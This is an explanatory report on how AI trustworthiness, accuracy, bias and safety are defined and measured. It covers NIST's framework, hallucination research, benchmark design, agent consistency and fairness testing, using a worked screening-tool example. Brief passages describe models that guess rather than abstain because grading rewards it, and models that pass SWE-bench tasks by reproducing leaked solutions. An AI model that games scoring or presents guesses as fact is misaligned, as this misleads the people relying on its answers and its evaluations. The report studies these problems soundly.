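# Trustworthiness of AI systems: accuracy, freedom from bias and reliable training data

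## What trustworthiness, accuracy, bias and safety mean

The trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people have good grounds for relying on it for its intended use. A hospital using a program to read scans, a bank using one to score loan applicants and a student asking a chatbot a history question must each decide whether to act on the system's answer. Several problems bear on that decision, and each can occur without the others. The answers may be false, or they may be right on average but much less accurate for one group of people than for another. The training data may contain mistakes or come from a population unlike the one the system now serves. Users may rely too much on even a good system in some cases and too little in others. Whether the system causes harm is a separate question.

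On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal departments to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still write "AI". This report also uses "AI", because developers typically reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

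### How a model learns and how developers test it

Most current AI systems depend on machine learning. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes Mitchell's 1997 definition, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks improves with experience. The experience is training data. For a program that reads scans, each training example pairs an image with a label, which is the recorded answer for that image and may be wrong. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Training software runs each example through the model, compares the output with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns in a similar way from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Low error on the training data proves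 little, since a model can simply memorise its examples. Developers therefore measure performance on a test set of examples held back from training. This detects memorising but can miss other faults. For example, a model that has only seen sheep on grass may take any animal on grass for a sheep, and the test will not reveal this if its photographs show sheep on grass too.

### A screening tool

In an invented example, a hospital tests a tool that screens patients for a disease. The hospital runs it on 10,000 patients who were not in the training data and whose true condition is already known. The tool either flags a patient as "probably ill" or does not. The patients belong to two groups, such as two ethnic groups, two age bands or the patients of two clinics.

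| Group | Patients | Ill | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 720 | 360 |
| B | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 90 |

An ill patient without a flag is a miss. A healthy patient with one is a false alarm.

### Trusting a person and relying on a thing

A doctor may trust this tool, rely on it, do both or do neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Relying on the tool means acting on its output. The doctor may distrust the tool but follow its flags because hospital policy requires it, or she may trust a tool that performs badly. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses two terms from the philosopher Onora O'Neill for mismatches between trust and trustworthiness: misplaced trust is trust in something that does not deserve it, and misplaced mistrust is a lack of trust in something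 that does.

Philosophers have written mostly about trust between people, and most of them hold that it involves more than reliance. A much-cited argument comes from Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may have to go on buying at the local shop. They still rely on it, Baier observed, though they no longer trust. For her the difference lies in good will: to trust people is to depend on their good will towards you, whereas you can rely on their habits, their fears or their interest in profit. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one morning they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trusting, Baier wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". (Later writers tend to drop the middle term and treat every breach of trust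 as a betrayal, a misreading that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* sets out to correct.)

Good will is a weak criterion for trust. People trust strangers without assuming any particular good will in them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Philosophers have proposed replacements, such as a moral commitment by the person trusted, but still disagree about which is right. All these proposals depend on the motives or obligations of whoever is trusted, which makes them hard to apply to machines.

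Ryan applied the point to AI by breaking trust down into parts. Someone who trusts another to do a thing is confident that they will do it, believes them competent, and is vulnerable if they fail. AI systems can satisfy all of these conditions. But on the accounts Ryan accepts, trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and assumes that the other party acts from good will or a sense of what they owe. A system that feels nothing has no good will, and nobody can sensibly blame it. AI easily meets a thinner account, on which trusting is just predicting good performance, but Ryan replies that this describes reliance, not trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but they would be foolish to trust him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* also concludes that AI in medicine can be reliable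 but not trustworthy.

The phrase "trustworthy AI" is probably confused if "trust" is meant in Baier's sense. Engineers, however, use the word in a sense that never involved good will. *Trustworthiness* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and applies the term to products, data and organisations. This definition covers much of what Ryan calls reliability, so a good part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

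Ryan worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. He imagines a car manufacturer that denies responsibility for a crash because the vehicle made its own decisions. When a screening tool misses an ill patient, the people who built, bought and used it are accountable, and the words used to describe the tool should not obscure that. Ryan limited his argument to AI built for narrow tasks, which doesn't describe a general chatbot well, but his point about responsibility applies to chatbots too.

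The ISO/IEC wording also has a weakness, because it relies on expectations, which can be too low or absurdly high. A system does not become more worthy of reliance because its buyers expected little. It is safer to define trustworthiness for a particular use. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) does this by describing trustworthiness as a composite property, made up of the capabilities a system must maintain to function correctly in its context. The same screening tool might be worth relying on to decide whom to examine first, but not to tell a patient that she is healthy. The word "verifiable" is worth keeping, because a tool that happens to be right, with no evidence to show it, gives a doctor no grounds for relying on it.

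Policy documents are often vaguer than this. Assaad's *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?* lists initiatives from the United Nations, the European Union, the United States and Australia that promote trustworthy AI without defining trust.

### NIST's seven characteristics

A more detailed account comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American federal agency for measurement and standards, in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that matters here, gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

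- valid and reliable: evidence shows that it does its intended job, and it goes on doing it;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results;
- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means;
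- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their information;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, because NIST regards it as a necessary condition. Validating a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A system that does not meet them does not do its job, and its other merits do not make it useful. For example, no hospital should want a screening tool that misses half of the ill patients, even if it encrypts every record, logs every decision and explains every flag.

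Accuracy alone does not make a system trustworthy. NIST considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable, as well as secure but unfair ones, and says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Its diagram shows accountability and transparency as a vertical box beside the other characteristics because they relate to all of them. For example, transparency does not guarantee accuracy, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate.

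The characteristics can also conflict. When data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, and a developer may have to choose between a model that predicts better and one that people can interpret. NIST relies on human judgment in each setting to resolve these tradeoffs and to choose the measures and the thresholds a system must reach.

### Accuracy and reliability

NIST adopts the ISO/IEC definition of accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, or to the values accepted as true. The second part of the definition matters because a model is scored against the labels in its test set, whether or not they are right. As a percentage, accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. NIST also asks for measures of false alarms and misses, test sets that represent the conditions of real use, and attention to how people and the system perform together. It suggests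 reporting results separately for different segments of the data, which for the screening tool would mean groups A and B.

Reliability has two meanings in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. For systems in general, it is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions, which is the meaning NIST uses. In cybersecurity, it is consistency of intended behaviour and results. Accuracy needs a separate term because results can be consistent but wrong, as when bathroom scales read two kilograms too heavy every morning. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) requires results to be correct as well as consistent for a system to be reliable. Its working group would test reliability on data like the training data and on somewhat different data, and would check whether the system recognises inputs unlike any it has seen. It would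 also check calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Robustness, a related property, is the ability to maintain performance when circumstances vary. ISO/IEC defined it in two ways in 2022, using "any" circumstances in its standard on AI terms and "a variety of" circumstances in its trustworthiness vocabulary. The European Defence Agency adopted "any", a requirement no real system could meet.

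Accuracy depends on the training data. Under the standard definition in *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), training data is representative when its size, distribution and composition are sufficient to train a model that is acceptably correct for the target population. A collection of scans could therefore be representative for group A but not for group B. Reliable training data must also be correct, have a known origin and be free from tampering.

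### Bias

Smith gives the ISO/IEC definition of bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". This definition is neutral, whereas in ordinary speech a bias is a fault. Taken literally, the definition covers the screening tool's different treatment of ill and healthy patients, which is the tool's purpose. Standards writers therefore call the fault "unwanted bias", and NIST calls it "harmful" bias.

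NIST divides bias into three kinds according to where it arises. Systemic bias is present in data sets, in the practices of organisations and in the wider society. For example, if members of one group have long had less access to doctors, hospital records will show fewer of their illnesses. Computational and statistical bias often comes from samples that do not represent the population. Human-cognitive bias comes from people, such as a doctor who takes an AI system's warning more seriously for one kind of patient than for another. All three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. NIST also holds that removing harmful bias does not guarantee fairness, because a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

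Two kinds of bias need separate tests. Group bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them, and it can be checked using the screening table. Political slant is a systematic lean in a language model's answers towards one side of a political dispute, and the table's counts of ill and healthy patients don't help to detect it. Accounts of trustworthiness can also easily leave out bias. ISO/IEC's examples of the characteristics of trustworthiness include accuracy, reliability and safety, but not bias or fairness.

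### Safety

Under the ISO/IEC definition, which NIST repeats, a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Other bodies define safety differently. The European Defence Agency's list of safety properties includes protection of the AI against reverse engineering, a weapon's degree of autonomy, certification, and the sovereignty of member states, several of which have little to do with injury.

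Sources also differ on how safety relates to trustworthiness. NIST includes safety among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so an unsafe system is less trustworthy. The common phrase "safe and trustworthy AI" suggests that a system could have either quality without the other. Assaad's account falls between these. She explains trust in a machine by how "reliably and safely" people can use it, which makes safety a part of trust but distinct from reliability. The following sections treat trustworthiness and safety separately, because a system can give correct answers and still do harm. They use "trustworthiness" to mean that people have good grounds to rely on a system's output, and "safety" to mean freedom from unacceptable risk of harm.

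## Measuring whether outputs are correct

Testing the screening tool begins with stating how it will be used, because that determines what harm each error does. Here the hospital uses the tool to choose which patients see a specialist this week, so a false alarm wastes an appointment and a miss delays treatment. NIST wants accuracy measurements to reflect that some failures do more harm than others.

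### Comparisons and measures

In the hospital's test, the tool flagged 840 of the 1,000 ill patients and 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones. It correctly classified those 840 ill patients and the other 8,550 healthy ones, so 9,390 of its 10,000 outputs were correct, an accuracy of 93.9%. That is only 3.9 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a tool that calls everyone healthy, which would never find an illness but would still score 90% because 90% of these patients are healthy.

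Beating that tool is a low bar. Where doctors already read the scans, the hospital should compare the tool with the doctors' own results on the same patients. Chatbots, too, should be compared with what people would otherwise use. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. The testers turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions for chatbots and search engines. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were better than the search engines at not repeating them uncritically, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. This comparison is more useful to someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine than the chatbot's error rate alone.

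Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that the hospital cares about differently. The tool missed 160 of 1,000 ill patients, a miss rate of 16%. It flagged 450 of 9,000 healthy patients, a false alarm rate of 5%. Of the 1,290 patients it flagged, 840 were ill, a precision of 65%. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs to know the precision, while the miss rate matters most to somebody who has the disease.

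Accuracy and precision change when the disease becomes rarer. The miss rate and the false alarm rate do not change for that reason alone, because the first is calculated only from ill patients and the second only from healthy ones. The table shows what happens if the hospital offers the tool to the general public, of whom 1% are ill, assuming both error rates stay the same.

| Per 10,000 patients | 10% ill | 1% ill |
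|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 840 | 84 |
| Ill, missed | 160 | 16 |
| Healthy, flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 90% | 99% |
| Precision | 65% | 14.5% |

Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but about six in seven flags are now wrong, and the tool is less accurate than one that labels everyone healthy. A supplier could truthfully advertise "almost 95% accurate" in both settings. In practice, the error rates would probably change too, because any disease in people who feel well tends to be earlier and milder, which makes it harder to see on a scan.

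### When to flag a patient

Many screening tools first estimate the probability that a patient is ill and then flag everyone above some threshold. The costs of the two errors determine where the threshold should lie. Write *p* for the probability of illness, C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss. Flagging the patient is a mistake if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Leaving her unflagged is a mistake if she is ill, at an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

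(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If missing an illness and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the hospital should flag patients who are more likely ill than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should flag patients whose probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Testing the tool can't determine this ratio, so somebody has to weigh a delayed diagnosis against a wasted appointment and a frightened patient. The hospital should write the ratio down before it sees the test results.

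If a false alarm again counts as one unit of harm and a miss as nine, the tool is worth using even when only 1% of patients are ill. It produces 495 false alarms and 16 misses, or 639 units of harm. Calling everyone healthy is more accurate but produces 100 misses, or 900 units. The tool's precision also supports using it, because a flagged patient has a 14.5% chance of being ill, which is above the 10% threshold for following a flag. If a miss were only five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 16.7% and the flags would not be worth following.

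Lowering the threshold finds more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, since any supplier can get a miss rate of zero by flagging every patient. The rule also depends on the tool's probabilities being well calibrated, which must be tested separately.

### The test set and the margin of error

The test patients should resemble those the tool will serve, with the same scanners, the same range of ages and the same share of blurred images and borderline cases. Hospitals can easily miss a mismatch. Dropping unreadable scans from the test inflates the measured accuracy of a tool that will have to handle them in use. Patients whose true condition is known are often those a doctor already suspected were ill, and their disease may be more obvious than that of other patients. NIST asks developers to document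 their test methods and results, and to keep testing after the system is in use, because scanners and patients change.

A test on a sample also leaves some uncertainty due to chance. For a rate *r* measured on *n* cases, the standard error is roughly the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, and an interval of about two standard errors either way will contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. For the tool's accuracy, *n* is 10,000 and the interval runs from 93.4% to 94.4%. For the miss rate, *n* is only the 1,000 ill patients, so the interval is wider, from about 14% to 18%. If the test had instead used 10,000 members of the public, with 1% of them ill, it would still have measured accuracy precisely, but the miss rate would have been based on only 100 cases, and the interval around the same 16% would have run from about 9% to 23%. Results for separate groups are based on fewer cases than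 the overall results, so they are less certain. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, so a large but unrealistic sample gives a narrow interval around the wrong figure.

An AI tool that analyzes medical scans normally gives the same output for the same scan, so one run per patient is enough. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so testers have to run each question more than once.

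### Why language models produce falsehoods

A language model's output is harder to mark than a flag because it is free text, which a person or another model must compare with a reference answer. The output may also be an admission that the model does not know. The error that worries users most is hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn.

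Falsehoods in the training text explain some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would produce errors even if its training text contained none. Their argument concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to imitate a large body of text by assigning a probability to every possible passage. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as a sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, and reject it otherwise. In the simplest case, without prompts, Kalai and colleagues prove that

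error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to the statements it would accept and how often such statements occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, which leaves the sorting error. If a model's probabilities don't separate a person's true birthday from the false ones, the model will produce false ones when it writes.

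Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Their reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed how to estimate the chance of meeting something new. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text likewise indicates how many are missing from it.

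Kalai and colleagues agree that a program can avoid hallucinating altogether by looking answers up in a database and otherwise saying "I don't know". Their theorem implies only that such a program would imitate its training text poorly. Hallucination therefore follows from the pretraining objective and is not inevitable for AI systems in general. Not all errors come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

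### How grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive this stage because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will get higher accuracy and rank above one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank such a reply below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

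They propose putting a confidence threshold *t* into the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, which does not fit its own formula.) This is the same calculation as for the screening tool. Put *t*/(1 − *t*) for the cost of a false alarm and 1 for the cost of a miss, and the flagging rule gives a threshold of *t*. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where *t* is zero and any guess is worth making.

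Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to the benchmarks developers already compete on. They think a separate hallucination test would do little while the prominent tests still reward guesses. Giving a model access to a search engine helps with missing facts but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than not answering when the search finds nothing.

The proof about pretraining is convincing within its assumptions. The explanation of why hallucinations persist is more speculative, because it rests on an argument about incentives and a small survey of benchmarks, with no experiment showing that a change in grading made a model hallucinate less. It is still plausible, since companies advertise benchmark scores and so have a strong incentive to train for them.

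### Hallucination rates

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), have short, exact answers and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model works from memory, without a search engine. It is told that it should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai's rule, although the instructions do not include that number.

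The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which readers can easily misunderstand. It is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%. Another model answers 20 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and declines 72, for a rate of 8/80, or 10%. But only 11% of the answers the first model gives are wrong, compared with 29% for the second, so the first model's answers are more reliable even though its hallucination rate is five times as high.

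Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. In the results up to November, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next with 8%. A low rate is evidence that a model declines to answer when it should, but it does not measure how much the model knows. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest main score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. Subtracting 67 from 79 shows that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It did not get 21% right, so its hallucination rate must be near 57%.

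Results were much worse a year earlier, when Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models. The best score was 4.8, and only three models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. No model answered more questions correctly than OpenAI's GPT-5, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Progress since then has been uneven. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on the older question set had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, without a loss of accuracy.

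All these models receive the same instruction to abstain when unsure, but some follow it far better than others. That fits Kalai's view that hallucination depends heavily on how developers train and reward a model. The rates don't predict performance in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis deliberately chose hard questions and allowed no searching, whereas most people ask easier questions of chatbots that can look things up.

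### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the largest study of everyday questions, in this case about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC in 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which meant adding a slant that the cited source did not have.

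They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This figure covers all five criteria, though news reports often repeat it as if nearly half of the answers were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, such as claims that the cited page did not support. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20%. Much of the sourcing trouble came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the others. In one answer, about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme as if it were serious and linked to an unrelated newspaper video.

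The share of answers with significant issues, not counting sourcing problems, varied widely with the kind of question. It was 9% for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing. Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added, the assistants refused to answer only 17 times.

The study's results probably look worse than an ordinary user's experience, for two reasons. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which put unusual weight on sourcing. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience and want more control over how AI companies use their work. But journalists are well placed to notice when a quotation from their own station is wrong. Some questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán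 is a dictator, have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against.

The study tested the assistants as they were in May and June 2025, and they were already improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. No newer round seems to have replaced it, as *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026. The study is therefore weak evidence about today's assistants, though it is good evidence about those of 2025.

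### Whether repeated runs agree

Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models through their benchmark ten times and found that the overall scores hardly changed. But an average over thousands of questions can stay stable while users get different answers to the same question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

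Inconsistency matters more when the model acts. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a company database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks involved web research and working with files, and another simulated an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next word. Some variation remains even then, because calculations are rounded slightly differently depending on how busy the servers are.

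Outcome consistency measures how much an agent's repeated runs on the same task agree. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. Because an agent that fails every time scores 1, the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. It can distinguish between agents that are equally accurate. For example, one agent might solve the same 80 tasks out of 100 every day, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task, so both are 80% accurate. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks to give to someone else, while the second agent will complete five repetitions of a task without a failure only about a third of the time.

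Outcome consistency was low for every model. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also caused some agents to fail, although most handled tool failures well. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' stated confidence into one reliability score. That score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster.

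This evidence comes from two benchmarks, with the agent built one way for each, and newer models have appeared since. The customer service tasks did show moderate gains. How much inconsistency is acceptable again depends on the use. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still help a programmer who reviews its work, but it should not issue refunds unattended.

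### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

All of these figures assume the reference answers are right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and paid people to examine them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Errors on this scale could change which model scored higher, and simpler models sometimes overtook more complex ones once the labels were corrected.

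A small number of wrong labels can also substantially distort the screening tool's measured precision. Suppose that 90 of the 9,000 patients recorded as healthy were ill and their doctors had missed it. If the tool flags 84% of them, as it does other ill patients, then about 76 of its 450 apparent false alarms were correct. Its true precision is therefore 71% rather than the measured 65%.

Faults are sometimes far more common than this. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore kept only the other 26. The agents' accuracy was markedly higher on these tasks, and their stated confidence also looked better, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

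SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of programming ability, could also reject correct repairs. Its 500 tasks come from real faults in public software projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the program's code, and its repair passes if the program then passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 with software engineers who reviewed 1,699 tasks to remove bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the description didn't mention, and others checked for repairs to faults that the description left out.

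The 59.4% applies to tasks that the auditors chose because a model struggled with them, not to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If those tasks can't be solved fairly, no model can get a legitimate score much above 84%.

A model can still pass a flawed task if it has seen the solution. The software projects are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced details that could only have come from training. Gemini reproduced one task's description and the original programmers' fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, in which the name required by the hidden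 tests appeared.

Wrong answer keys lower scores and leaked test material raises them, so you can't tell from a score alone which effect is larger. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page.

Keeping the questions secret is the usual defence against leaks. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that NIST would grade models on data exclusive to its platform. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in an answer key they cannot see. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and withholds the rest. This also helps it detect leaks, because models that had trained on the published questions should do better on those than on the secret ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis compared the two for 86 models and found that scores on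 the published questions were on average 0.2 points lower.

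## Testing for differences between groups of people

The screening tool misses 10% of the ill patients in group A and 40% of those in group B, although its accuracy differs by only three percentage points (94.5% for group A and 91.5% for group B). A supplier could cite the accuracy figures to say that the tool works well for everyone.

The tool's miss rate is 30 percentage points higher in group B than in group A, but its accuracy is only 3 points lower, because only a tenth of the patients in each group are ill and the tool does equally well with healthy patients in both. The overall miss rate of 16% also obscures the difference, since four-fifths of the ill patients belong to group A.

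| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of patients flagged | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Precision | 67% | 57% |

### How many patients the test needs

Some difference between groups will appear by chance. Group B's miss rate is based on 200 ill patients, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 33% and 47%. The margin for group A, with 800 ill patients, is about 2 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 30 points.

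If the hospital had tested a tenth as many people, group B would have had only 20 ill patients and a margin of error of about 21 points. A 30-point gap would still have been clear, but smaller gaps would have been hard to interpret. Even if the tool really missed 10% of ill patients in both groups, about 13% of tests this size would show a miss rate of 20% or more in group B.

Small samples also hide real gaps. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, includes a simulation of a true five-point gap in error rates. A standard statistical test detected the gap 9% of the time with 500 patients per group and 73% of the time with 8,000. All 78 patient groups in the *KAISEN* benchmark had fewer than 8,000 members. The median size was 308, and the smallest group, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Combining two characteristics shrinks groups quickly, although a tool may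 perform worst for such a combination. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group of only a few people may never yield conclusive evidence of bias, however large the observed gap.

"We found no significant difference" is therefore weak reassurance about a small group. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical method detected the same artificial gap in about 9% of runs when the affected group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling such small groups unresolved, then collecting more data, pooling similar groups or examining how the system reaches its decisions. To measure group B's miss rate to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would need nearly 400 ill patients from that group. It can look for patients who have already been diagnosed instead of screening thousands of people, but their illness may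 be more obvious than usual.

### What should be equal

With enough patients, the hospital can measure every figure in the table, but it still has to decide which of them should match. NIST warns that fairness standards are hard to define because perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and may change with the application.

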